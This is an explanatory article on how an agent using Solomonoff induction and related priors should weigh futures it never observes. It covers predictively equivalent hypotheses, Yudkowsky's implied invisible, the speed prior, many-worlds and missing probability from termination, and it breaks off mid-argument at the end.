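# How an agent should weigh futures it will never observe when it predicts itself

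## Observations, hypotheses and four ways a future can go unobserved

An agent is anything that receives observations and can act on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. It can eventually check most of its predictions, as when it compares a weather forecast with the next day's weather. But there are some possible futures it will never observe. The agent may die before they happen, or they may happen too far away for any trace to reach it. Two accounts of the future may also agree on everything the agent could ever observe and differ only about the rest.

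Several fields deal with the question of what probability an agent should give to futures it will never observe, and how much weight those futures deserve in its decisions. In algorithmic probability, a branch of theoretical computer science, researchers approach it by considering which programs could be producing the observations. Philosophers of science face it when a theory implies things that nobody can check. It also comes up in the study of self-locating belief, which concerns an agent's uncertainty about who, where or when it is. The question gets harder when the future is the agent's own, because death or copying also determines who is left to observe anything.

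### One observation at a time

In the usual formal setting, an agent receives a sequence of symbols, often bits, and before each one arrives it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a function from finite bit strings to probability distributions over the next bit. The string so far is the agent's *observation history*. A *continuation* is a way the future could go from there. An *unobserved continuation* is a continuation, or part of one, that none of the agent's future observations will reveal.

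The bits can encode camera images, thermometer readings or speech. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference can be phrased as predicting what comes next in a sequence. If the agent also acts, its history alternates between actions and observations.

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to every possible observation history. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before. The hypothesis that a deck of cards is in one particular order gives probability 1 to a single card at each step and 0 to all the others. A program can also be a hypothesis, since its output predicts what the agent will see. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a hypothesis need not describe any mechanism behind the observations. Most hypotheses do describe one, and different mechanisms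 can give exactly the same probabilities.

An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is right can hold many at once. It gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and its overall probability for a history $x$ is the weighted average, or *Bayesian mixture*:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

Once $x$ has come in, Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to $x$, then rescales so that the weights again sum to 1:

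$$w(\nu \mid x) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

The prediction for the next symbol is the average of the hypotheses' own predictions under the new weights.

Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses about a string of bits: that every bit is 1, that the bits alternate starting with 1, and that each bit is a fair coin flip. Their prior weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The agent then observes a 1, then another 1.

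| | Before any observation | After 1 | After 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 0.571 | 0.615 | 0.941 |
| Weight of "alternating" | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| Predicted probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.929 | 0.654 | 0.971 |

The first 1 doesn't change the relative weights of "always 1" and "alternating", because both gave it probability 1. It only lowers the weight of the coin hypothesis. The second 1 rules out "alternating". The coin hypothesis is never ruled out, but each further 1 lowers its weight.

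### The universal prior and AIXI

The weights in that example halve from one hypothesis to the next. They are what the agent would get if the three hypotheses were programs of three, four and five bits and it used the *universal prior*, an idea that goes back to a 1964 paper by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and more weight the shorter its program. A program of $\ell$ bits contributes $2^{-\ell}$, so one extra bit halves the contribution. That is also the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. To get the probability of a history $x$, one adds up the contributions of all the programs whose output starts with $x$, counting only the minimal ones, which stop producing $x$ if they lose any bits from the end:

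$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $x*$ stands for any output beginning with $x$.

Rathmanner and Hutter justify giving short programs more weight by assuming that all programs of some fixed length are equally likely. Suppose that length is ten bits, which allows 1,024 strings. A program that needs only seven bits leaves the last three free, so eight of the strings run it. A program that needs eight bits leaves two free, so only four strings run it. The shorter program is therefore twice as likely to be run, even though every string is equally likely.

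The universal prior guarantees a limit on how much worse an agent predicts than any hypothesis in its mixture. Measure a predictor's loss on each symbol as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit and 1/4 means two. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by more than $-\log_2$ of that hypothesis's prior weight. If a 100-bit program predicts the sequence well, the agent loses at most 100 bits more than if it had used that program from the start, however long the sequence runs.

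The universal prior also has drawbacks. Nobody can compute its predictions exactly, and Sterkenburg recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method could fully replace them. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.5 or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The choice of machine also matters, since a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Sterkenburg points out that the probabilities two machines assign to a given sequence can differ by any ratio. He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method predicts well, because the proofs only need each hypothesis to have some positive weight. This doubt matters most where observations cannot separate two hypotheses, because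 their relative weight then depends entirely on the prior.

Marcus Hutter devised the agent AIXI by adding actions and rewards. In each cycle, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward, averaging over all programs that could be its environment and that fit its history so far, each weighted by $2^{-\ell}$ (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). No other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though some do better in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Like the prior, AIXI is uncomputable. It is also outside the environment it models, whereas an *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, and that world can change or destroy it.

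### Four cases that are easy to confuse

**Predictively equivalent hypotheses.** Two people play cards online. One thinks the server shuffles the whole deck before the first deal. The other thinks the server stores no order and picks each card at random from those left as it deals. For someone who sees only the cards dealt, any sequence of cards is equally probable under both theories. Each update by Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies both theories' weights by the same number, and the ratio between them always equals the prior ratio.

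Such pairs are easy to construct with programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes stretches of input that, like comments in code, don't change the output. Agreement with all the data *so far* is a much weaker relation than predictive equivalence. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) compares general relativity with a variant in which gravity turns repulsive in the year 2100. Today's evidence supports both equally well, but they aren't predictively equivalent, because people alive in 2100 could tell which was right.

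**Implied but uncheckable facts.** A man gets off a train, and the woman who sat opposite never sees or hears of him again. What she knows about people implies that he ate and slept that night. She could perhaps have followed him to check, but some facts in cosmology can't be checked even in principle. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines sending a photon into empty space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, after some point nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect the sender. Yudkowsky argues that the sender needs no separate belief about the photon, because its continued existence follows from physical laws she already believes on visible evidence. A belief that the photon had hit a speck of dust would be separate, because no general law implies it.

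One reader of the essay objected that there is nothing to argue about with someone who thinks the universe stops at the edge of what can affect him, because he expects the same experiences as everyone else. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky holds that such claims are still true or false. For example, he considers the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on a certain day in 2003 to be meaningful and false, although no experiment will ever test it.

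Carroll distinguishes a theory that makes a definite claim about something unobservable from a theory that explains nothing we observe. A theory in which space contains many regions with different local physics may be of the first kind and still help explain what we see here. Some versions are partly testable. In one, other regions form as expanding bubbles, and if enough form, some will have collided with ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to limit the theory's parameters.

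**Termination** is the end of an agent's stream of observations, whatever the cause. For example, a patient who has a dangerous operation will observe the outcome only if he survives. A program can represent termination by printing a finite string and then nothing more. The probabilities for the next observation may then sum to less than 1, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this *missing probability* as the agent's chance of dying.

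Termination is not a case of predictive equivalence, because a hypothesis under which observations stop after the tenth assigns a different probability to an eleventh than a hypothesis under which they continue. But the agent can update only if the eleventh observation occurs.

**Divided successors.** The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner copies its memory, including its floor plans and log of past runs, into two new machines. One goes to work in the flat, and the owner never switches on the other. Both are *successors* of the old machine, meaning later systems that continue it, but only the first will observe anything. If the owner had put the second machine to work in an office, both would observe something, but each would miss what the other saw. What should the old machine have predicted it would see next?

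The one-observation-at-a-time setting assumes a single stream of observations, so it has no obvious place for this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then the agent no longer has well-defined input and output channels. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics raises the same difficulty, because it holds that a measurement leaves a version of the observer in each of several branches. The branches could in principle recombine and reveal one another, but Carroll notes that this would probably take far longer than the age of the universe.

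### Three questions for each case

In each of these cases, we can ask what probability the unobserved thing gets, whether that probability changes any prediction about what the agent will observe, and whether it should affect what the agent does. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, and some have argued that this is legitimate. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, from a purely utilitarian standpoint, only a model's predictions are important, because what matters is making effective decisions. If they are right, a probability should affect the agent's choices only if it changes a prediction.

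Yudkowsky's essay challenges this with an example. Suppose you can send a ship to found a colony so far away that no message from it will ever come back. You would predict the same observations for yourself whether the colonists live happily or the ship blinks out of existence on the way. Most people would still want to know which will happen before paying for the ship. Another reader of the essay suggested a grimmer version, in which a sealed box tortures the person inside for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence.

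Rathmanner and Hutter leave the agent's utility function completely general, so they could reply that an agent can care about colonists. But the utility of such an agent depends on more than what it observes, so it can't choose actions just by predicting its observations. AIXI is a poor guide here, because it always receives the reward it maximises together with an observation.

The three questions take a different form in each case:

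| | What probability does it get? | Does that probability change a prediction? | Should it affect a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictively equivalent hypotheses | If no evidence can separate them, what should fix the ratio of their weights? | Does it matter to any forecast how their combined weight divides between them? | Could an agent have reason to act differently under one than under the other? |
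| Implied but uncheckable facts | Does the fact get the full probability of the theory that implies it? | Would the theory predict as well with the uncheckable part cut out? | Should an agent give anything up for people it will never hear from? |
| Termination | How likely is it that no further observation comes, and what could count as evidence? | Should a forecast of the next observation leave room for there being none? | How good or bad is an ending, compared with going on? |
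| Divided successors | What is the probability of "what I will see next" when successors see different things? | Does a successor that observes nothing alter what the others should expect? | How should the agent weigh one successor's future against another's? |

A single event can belong in more than one row, depending on who is considering it and when. Suppose one of the colony's planners has herself copied, and the copy travels on the ship. Before the copying, she faces a future with divided successors. Afterwards, the woman who stayed at home has only an implied, uncheckable fact about a ship she will never hear from again. The copy has to consider termination, since the ship may not survive the trip. Suppose also that a colleague at home insists that ships cease to exist once they are out of reach, but agrees with everyone else about all that people at home will ever observe. His theory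 and standard physics are predictively equivalent for the people at home.

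## Hypotheses and things that make no difference to observations

### Two programs with one output

Suppose that a 10-bit program and a 15-bit program print exactly the same endless string of bits. (The longer one isn't just the shorter one with five unread bits at the end, because the universal prior counts only minimal programs.) Together they contribute this much to the probability of any long stretch of the string:

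$$2^{-10} + 2^{-15} = \frac{32}{32768} + \frac{1}{32768} = \frac{33}{32768} \approx 0.001$$

The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one. Any new observation either fits both programs or rules out both, so this ratio stays the same while they remain possible.

That ratio has no effect on forecasts, because the pair's two weights enter them only as a sum. A rival 10-bit program might print the same first hundred bits as the pair but then print a 1 where they print a 0. If these three are the only programs left after a hundred bits, the agent gives a probability of 33/65, or about 0.508, that the next bit is 0. Without the 15-bit program, the probability would be exactly 0.5. But if the pair swapped weights, so that the longer program supplied 32 parts and the shorter one supplied 1, the probability would still be 33/65.

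Programs with the same output can still model different worlds. For example, the 10-bit program might simulate the laws of physics, while the 15-bit program simulates the god Odin, who runs the same laws and never interferes. (Real programs for either would be far longer.) Should the agent then believe that Odin is 32 times as likely not to exist as to exist?

### Does each theory have its own probability?

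Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, argued about this in November 2010 after a member writing as cousin_it posted *A note on the description complexity of physical theories* (2010). Yudkowsky had claimed that the many-worlds interpretation is strictly simpler than theories of *collapse*, in which only one outcome of a quantum measurement survives. He argued that one could write both as programs and count the lines of code.

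cousin_it objected that programmers can rewrite a program without changing what it outputs. Someone who tidies up a program for Lagrangian mechanics might end up with one for Hamiltonian mechanics. These are two mathematically equivalent ways to formulate classical physics, and it would be strange for a prior to make one of them more likely to be true. He proposed measuring a theory's complexity by the shortest program that outputs the same predictions, whatever happens inside it. On this view, theories that predict the same things are a single hypothesis, and only the whole class has a probability.

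The definition of the universal prior fits this view well, since it assigns probabilities to strings of observations without referring to what a program is about. cousin_it also gave a good example from mathematics. Mathematicians can define a real number as an infinite binary expansion or as a Dedekind cut, which divides the fractions into a lower and an upper set. If adding each definition to the same physical theory produced two rival theories, at most one of them would be true, so at most one definition of the real numbers would be correct. Which one got the higher prior would depend on the programming language.

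His opponents replied that this treats theories that disagree about the world as the same theory. One compared the theory of evolution with the theory that God made everything look exactly as if evolution had occurred. The two predict the same observations, but few people would call them the same theory. Another member, shokwave, argued that "Odin exists and physics is as we know it" can't be more probable than "physics is as we know it", because it adds a premise.

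The argument from added premises is weaker than it looks. Adding alternatives to a statement ("it will rain, or snow, or hail") also makes it longer, but more probable. Physics as we know it also doesn't include the claim that Odin does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between an agnostic razor, which leaves out an unneeded entity, and an atheistic one, which denies that it exists. If physics as we know it has a probability of 0.9, then "physics with Odin" and "physics without Odin" could have probabilities of 0.45 each, or 0.01 and 0.89. Neither entails the other, so the rules of probability don't determine which is more probable.

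cousin_it came up with a better argument for his opponents in a second post, *The Strong Occam's Razor* (2010). It uses the sealed box that tortures its victim for fifty years. Consider the theory that the laws of physics make an exception for this box, so that the victim vanishes painlessly as soon as it closes. Outside the box, this theory and ordinary physics predict the same observations. Anyone who is still as reluctant to close the box as before apparently thinks the theory without the exception is more likely.

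One reader pointed out that people might refuse to close the box under either theory, since the victim is lost to everyone else anyway. Another suggested changing the example so that closing the box also prevents 45 years of torture somewhere observable. The choice then depends on how likely each theory is. If the two are equally likely, closing the box causes 25 expected years of torture and prevents 45, so someone who counts only years of torture should close it. If ordinary physics is 32 times as likely as the exception, closing the box causes about 48.5 expected years, so they should leave it open.

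cousin_it admitted that the argument crosses from what people ought to do to what is true. The reluctance can't prove that the victim stays in the box. But it does show that people who refuse to close the box have divided the probability within the class, whatever they say about theories with the same predictions.

One commenter gave a test that separates the examples well. Theories that can each be proved from the other are one theory in two notations, while theories that imply different unobservable things are distinct and can have different priors. By this test, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are one theory, and so are the versions that define the real numbers differently, but physics with Odin is a different theory from physics without him. cousin_it came to accept that many-worlds "contributes more probability to the equivalence class", though by his second post he had lost most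 of his certainty about the subject.

This concession leaves the two sides little to disagree about in forecasting. The sum includes both the 32 parts and the 1 part, and the remaining question is whether to treat them as degrees of belief. An agent that only wants to forecast its observations never needs to treat them that way, but one that cares what happens inside the box has to divide the sum somehow, and the universal prior at least offers a way to do so.

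### The photon and the invisible things that laws imply

Yudkowsky's photon, which leaves the sender's reach for ever, gives rise to a pair of this kind. Standard physics and a theory in which photons vanish once they are out of reach predict exactly the same observations for the sender. His argument in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that she should still believe in the photon goes roughly as follows:

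1. The sender gives probabilities to general laws. She believes the laws of physics because they are the simplest ones anyone has found that fit the evidence.
2. These laws have passed a huge number of tests on things people can observe.
3. The laws imply that a photon which meets nothing goes on existing.
4. Whatever a theory implies is at least as probable as the theory itself.

If she gives the laws a probability of 0.99, she must therefore give at least 0.99 to the claim that the photon still exists if it meets nothing. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the *implied invisible*. Belief in the *additional invisible* is belief in an unobservable thing or event that no tested law implies, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster eating the photon.

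The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. Every test of the laws took place within reach, so the tests support "energy is conserved everywhere" and "energy is conserved within reach" equally well. Yudkowsky answers that the restriction is an extra law, and extra laws lower a theory's prior probability. If it takes 20 bits to write "delete whatever can no longer affect the sender", the prior odds against it are $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one, and no observation by the sender will change these odds.

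So the argument depends on a preference for simple theories. Yudkowsky writes that he first thought his belief was that it's simpler for the photon to go on existing, but then decided this wasn't quite right, because the sender never weighs up the photon at all. One reader couldn't see the difference, and another explained that the prior is first used to choose the laws, which then determine what happens to the photon. This seems a fair account of the reasoning, but the reasoning still depends on the preference for simplicity in the same way.

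The argument also needs an answer to the 2010 dispute. If only the whole class has a probability, standard physics has no probability of its own to pass on to the photon. A commenter raised this objection with cousin_it, who took more than a day to understand it and then called it valid.

A reader called Caledonian attacked the photon argument more directly, arguing that conservation of energy is only a generalisation from experience, which physicists would abandon if energy ever did disappear. That's true, but the same applies to every law used to make predictions, including tomorrow's sunrise. He also held that existence is a relation between things, so the photon no longer exists relative to the sender once it can't affect her. This changes the meaning of "exists" without answering the worry about the distant colony, because the colonists could still exist relative to one another even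 if they didn't exist relative to the planner.

Yudkowsky advises leaving additional invisibles at their prior probability and not bothering to keep track of them. That probability needn't be tiny. If physics and astronomy give a photon a one in a thousand chance of hitting dust on its way, the sender should accept that probability, which follows from what she already believes. But she shouldn't become confident, without evidence, that this photon hit a speck.

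Yudkowsky admits an exception to his principle in theory, though he writes that he can't think of a case where it fails in human practice. Suppose that if you say the word "Niblick", invisible demons will torture 3^^^3 people for a year, somewhere nobody can ever check. The number 3^^^3, written in a notation for repeated exponentiation, is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if the story has a prior probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, the expected number of victims is enormous. Adding a few symbols to such a story can raise the stakes much faster than it lowers the probability, so an agent that multiplies the two can't ignore the story just because it is improbable. The exception affects how much weight unobserved futures should get in decisions, but it doesn't make the demons any more likely.

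### What should make a theory less likely?

The odds against the vanishing photon came from counting the bits in a law, but there are other ways to measure simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes syntactic simplicity, or elegance (the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles), from ontological simplicity, or parsimony (what the theory says exists). The two often conflict. Before anyone had seen Neptune, astronomers could explain the odd orbits of other planets by complicating the laws of motion or by positing one more planet, which kept the laws short but added to what exists.

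Ontological simplicity can mean fewer kinds of thing or fewer individual things. The philosopher David Lewis cared about kinds but saw "no presumption whatever" in favour of fewer individuals. Yet physicists seem to care about number in some cases. In the 1930s they found that a certain type of radioactive decay left a spin of ½ unaccounted for, and they posited that each decay emits one unseen particle, the neutrino, with that spin. Ten particles with a spin of 1/20 each would also have made up the difference, but nobody proposed ten.

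The philosopher Daniel Nolan examined this case in 1997. Experiments on other decays had never found a missing spin as small as 1/20. If neutrinos have a spin of ½, the easy explanation is that no particles with a spin of 1/20 exist. Someone who believes in the ten particles can't say this, and needs an extra law that the particles always come out in tens. On this account, the larger number of particles counts against the ten-particle theory only because it makes the laws longer or leaves more unexplained.

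By contrast, getting rid of a photon that has flown out of reach requires an extra law. Yudkowsky makes the same point about galaxies. A program that describes how matter behaves needs more memory to simulate a billion galaxies than to simulate one, but its code needn't be any longer.

One reader objected that a simulator can't predict anything without knowing where the quarks are, so their positions are as much a part of the program as the laws. Yudkowsky had already partly conceded this, saying that the exact positions do count against a model if it needs them to predict as well as it does. Another reader said that data the programmer has to supply should count, in compressed form, but that the memory a program fills as it runs should not. He wasn't sure that memory should count for nothing, though. He thought a very small penalty would make no difference to most questions but might decide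 between many-worlds and collapse.

### The speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disagrees more thoroughly with the idea that the amount of computation doesn't matter. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he imagines a "Great Programmer" with limited resources who computes our universe. He argues that we should then expect universes that take little computation, and that the prior probability of anything should be inversely proportional to the time needed to compute it.

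He calls the result the *speed prior*. *The New AI* states its basic postulate: the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$. The matching measure of complexity, *Levin complexity*, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps the program $p$ takes to print $x$. The formula roughly divides each program's usual weight by its running time.

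This can reverse the result for the pair of programs above. Suppose that the 10-bit program takes $2^{20}$ steps to print the observations so far, and the 15-bit program takes only $2^{10}$. The shorter program scores 10 + 20 = 30, and the longer one scores 15 + 10 = 25. The ratio is still 32 to 1, but now in favour of the longer program. The ratio can also change as the output grows, even though both programs fit all the data, because one may slow down more than the other.

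Under a prior that penalizes computation time, a program gains weight by not computing what its observer will never see. Skipping a single photon gains far too little to offset the 20-bit deletion rule, which lowers the program's weight by a factor of a million. But the same rule would also delete every galaxy that has moved out of reach. If a program spent nearly all its time on those galaxies, it might run more than a million times faster without them, and the speed prior would then give more weight to the theory in which they vanish.

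Schmidhuber gives two reasons for the speed prior, and one supports more than the other. The practical reason is that nobody can compute the universal prior. The speed prior is better in this respect, though not by as much as its name suggests. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that Schmidhuber's version can predict any deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. But computing the prior takes longer than polynomial time. They left open how well it predicts sequences with random elements, and proposed a variant that can handle many of them.

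This is a good reason to use a speed prior for forecasting, but not a reason to think that unobserved galaxies don't exist. A forecaster with a slow computer might leave them out of her calculations and still believe in them. To conclude that they probably don't exist, one needs Schmidhuber's other reason, that something with limited resources is computing the universe.

### The test case of quantum branches

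The many-worlds interpretation, with its branch for every outcome, implies far more unobserved things than one photon. Whether it pays a price for them depends on what lowers a theory's prior:

| What lowers the prior | Photon continues or vanishes? | Branches remain or collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the laws | Favours continuing, because vanishing needs an extra rule | Favours branches, because collapse needs an extra rule |
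| Kinds of thing | Neutral | Neutral, unless a "world" is a new kind of thing |
| Number of things | Slightly favours vanishing | Strongly favours collapse |
| Memory or computing time | Slightly favours vanishing | Can strongly favour collapse |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. He would count only *fundamental* entities against a theory and allow any number of derived ones. On this view, if the quantum state of the universe is fundamental and branches are just patterns in it, the branches don't count against the theory. Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant object that scientists don't choose between theories this way.

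For a rough estimate of how much running time matters, suppose that a program has to compute each branch separately and that the number of branches doubles at every measurement. After 25 measurements, it has done over two million times as much work as a program that keeps a single branch. Adding a 20-bit collapse rule lowers a program's prior weight by a factor of about one million, so the speed prior would by then favor the program with the rule. The universal prior never would, because it ignores running time. A real simulation might share work between branches, which would make the work grow more slowly.

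One commenter showed that ignoring computation and memory when judging a theory's simplicity can go too far. A very short program can run all possible programs, a little of each in turn, so somewhere in its work it generates anybody's observations. But a theory of your observations also has to pick them out from everything else the program generates, and the information needed to locate an observer matters for any theory that gives probabilities to observer states. Many-worlds has a smaller version of this problem. A program for one person's observations has to pick out that person's branch, much as a program for a collapse theory has to include the random outcomes.

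A commenter on *A note on the description complexity of physical theories* gave an example in which many-worlds and collapse make different predictions. Someone sends an electron towards a screen through two slits, and a quantum computer that simulates a person detects which slit it went through. After the simulated person has thought about the result, the experimenter runs the computation backwards, so that no record remains, and lets the electron carry on to the screen. Many-worlds predicts an interference pattern, the striped arrangement of hits that appears when both paths contribute. If the simulated person's observation caused collapse, leaving only one of the two possibilities, there would be no pattern.

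The same should hold, in principle, for a real person in perfect isolation, or for the whole Earth. Others in the thread replied that many supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, the best-known theory of collapse, treat collapse as a rule for predicting what an observer will see next, not as a physical process. On that reading, its predictions agree with those of many-worlds. One reader doubted that Copenhagen was definite enough to write as a program, and thought that many-worlds should be compared with more precise rivals.

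For theories of physical collapse, then, the prior matters only until someone does a good enough experiment. If collapse is only a rule for calculation, no experiment can settle the dispute, which is like the one about Odin. Someone can use the rule without deciding whether the other branches exist. Denying that they exist is an additional claim about things nobody can observe, and by Yudkowsky's standard it needs a reason.

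### The choice of machine

All these bit counts depend on the choice of programming language, or equivalently of universal machine. It's easy to alter the original machine to favour Odin. If the first bit of a program is 0, the new machine runs the 15-bit Odin program, and if the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as the original would. The new machine can still run every program the original could, but the Odin program now takes 1 bit and the plain physics program takes 11, so the ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of Odin.

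The usual reply is that enough data makes the choice of machine unimportant. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any continuation of a short string of observations, there is some machine that predicts it. But the predictions depend less on the machine as the string gets longer, and putting existing scientific knowledge at the front of the string can speed this up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more exactly that, on any deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

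This is a good reply for forecasts, but it doesn't help with hypotheses that make the same predictions. Data can correct for a bad choice of machine only where hypotheses predict different data. The two programs for physics predict all the same data, so the ratio between them is still 1,024 to 1 after a billion observations.

The reply also fails for agents that act. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that no comparable theorem can exist for AIXI, because a bad choice of machine can drastically affect its behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs some of these bad machines and suggests treating them as "unnatural".

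No definition of a natural machine is generally accepted. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another. He treated simulation as a random process that jumps from machine to machine, with short translations more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. He proved that no such distribution exists. We could instead require that a short program on a reference machine can simulate the chosen machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine.

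*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Solomonoff found a machine he considered objective but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought algorithmic probability needed some subjectivity.

*General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology* (Leuenberger, 2025) argues for the untyped lambda calculus as the language for defining simplicity. Every computation in this language consists of substituting expressions into one another. Leuenberger thinks common sense is enough to see that it is extremely simple, even though picking the simplest language in order to define simplicity may look circular. He wants a simple language because one with a large library of ready-made routines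 can make a complicated theory look short by hiding most of it in the library. My altered machine would be an extreme example, since it hides the whole Odin program behind a single bit.

He adds that the choice between simple languages makes little difference, because each can imitate the others with a short program. If that program is 100 bits long, two languages can differ by about 100 bits on the length of any theory. This is a small error for a theory of a million bits, but it could easily reverse which of two theories is shorter when their lengths differ by only 20 bits. If observations can't separate the theories, that 20-bit difference may be the only basis for choosing between them.

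Some comparisons are much safer than others. The vanishing theory is standard physics plus an exception, and writing the exception requires defining what is out of reach. That takes extra code in any language not designed around the exception. The same goes for Odin and the sealed box. The odds of a million to one may be wrong by a large factor, but only a contrived language would make the theory with the exception more likely. When neither theory contains the other, as with two quite different accounts of what lies beyond the observable universe, it's hard to have much confidence even about which is simpler.

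### Is your future self an implied invisible?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that "you can't interact with future-you" any more than the planner can interact with the distant colonists. You can affect the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow, just as the planner can affect the colonists by paying for their ship, but that person can't affect you as you are now. He described hunger as a drive to "manufacture" a well-fed future self, and compassion as a drive to manufacture other people who feel good.

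Most of Yudkowsky's argument about the photon also applies here. A woman who sets her alarm for seven has well-tested beliefs about bodies, sleep and clocks, which imply that someone with her memories will probably hear it. She doesn't need a separate belief that this person will exist, but she would need an extra law to conclude that the world stops at midnight. The implication is weaker than in the photon's case because people sometimes die in their sleep, so her beliefs give only a probability, as with the speck of dust.

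They don't so obviously imply that the person who hears the alarm will be *her*. If someone copied her overnight, a physical description of both people who woke up could leave open which of them, if either, she should expect to be. Ordinarily only one person wakes up, so most people don't notice that they have assumed they will be that person.

Her future self also differs from the colonists because, if she wakes up, she will remember setting the alarm and can check what she expected. The theory that everything stops at midnight is therefore a case of termination, not predictive equivalence, and she can only find out that it was false.

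## When a hypothesis predicts no further observations

The theory that the world stops at midnight predicts no observations after midnight. Similarly, the universal prior includes many programs that print some bits and then nothing more. If an agent gives these programs any weight, its probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1.

Suppose that an agent starts out with just three programs, all of which print 111 first:

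- Program A has a weight of 1/2 and goes on printing 1s for ever.
- Program B has a weight of 1/4 and prints 0s from then on.
- Program C has a weight of 1/4 and prints nothing more.

After observing 111, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 coming next and 1/4 to a 0. The remaining 1/4 could be the probability that the agent will never observe anything again, or it could just be the agent's weight on a program that makes no prediction. The agent could also remove the gap by scaling the other two probabilities up to 2/3 and 1/3. These readings lead to different forecasts.

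### Semimeasures and missing probability

An assignment of probabilities that allows for such a shortfall is a *semimeasure*. It gives every finite string $x$ a number $\nu(x)$ between 0 and 1, such that

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa) \ \text{ for every } x$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the empty string, and $xa$ is $x$ followed by the symbol $a$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that $\nu(x)$ is the probability of observing a string that *begins* with $x$. Every string that begins with 1111 or 1110 also begins with 111, so $\nu(111)$ must be at least $\nu(1111) + \nu(1110)$. It exceeds that sum if the string might end at 111. If $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$ and the two sides of the second condition are equal for every $x$, then $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure.

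The *missing probability* after $x$ is what the next-step probabilities lack:

$$L_\nu(x) = 1 - \sum_{a} \nu(a \mid x), \qquad \text{where } \nu(a \mid x) = \frac{\nu(xa)}{\nu(x)}$$

In the example, $\nu(111) = 1$, $\nu(1111) = 1/2$ and $\nu(1110) = 1/4$, so the missing probability after 111 is 1/4. After 1111 it is zero, because only program A still fits.

### Why the universal prior can't avoid it

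For every string, some program prints that string and then stops, so the universal prior has some missing probability after every history. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) trace this missing probability to programs that halt or enter infinite loops. Predictively equivalent programs don't contribute to it, because they all print the next bit and their weights count towards that bit's probability.

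An agent can't simply throw out the programs that stop, because no algorithm can determine which ones they are, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Consider a program that searches the whole numbers and prints a 0 whenever it finds two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It prints forever only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which is a well-known open question in number theory. If a running program prints a new bit, we know that it hadn't stopped, but a long silence may just mean that it's slow.

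Perhaps a cleverer prior could still give weight to every computable sequence without leaving anything missing. An argument that combines results from *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) and from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, rules this out for any prior that a computer can approach from below, as it can the universal prior:

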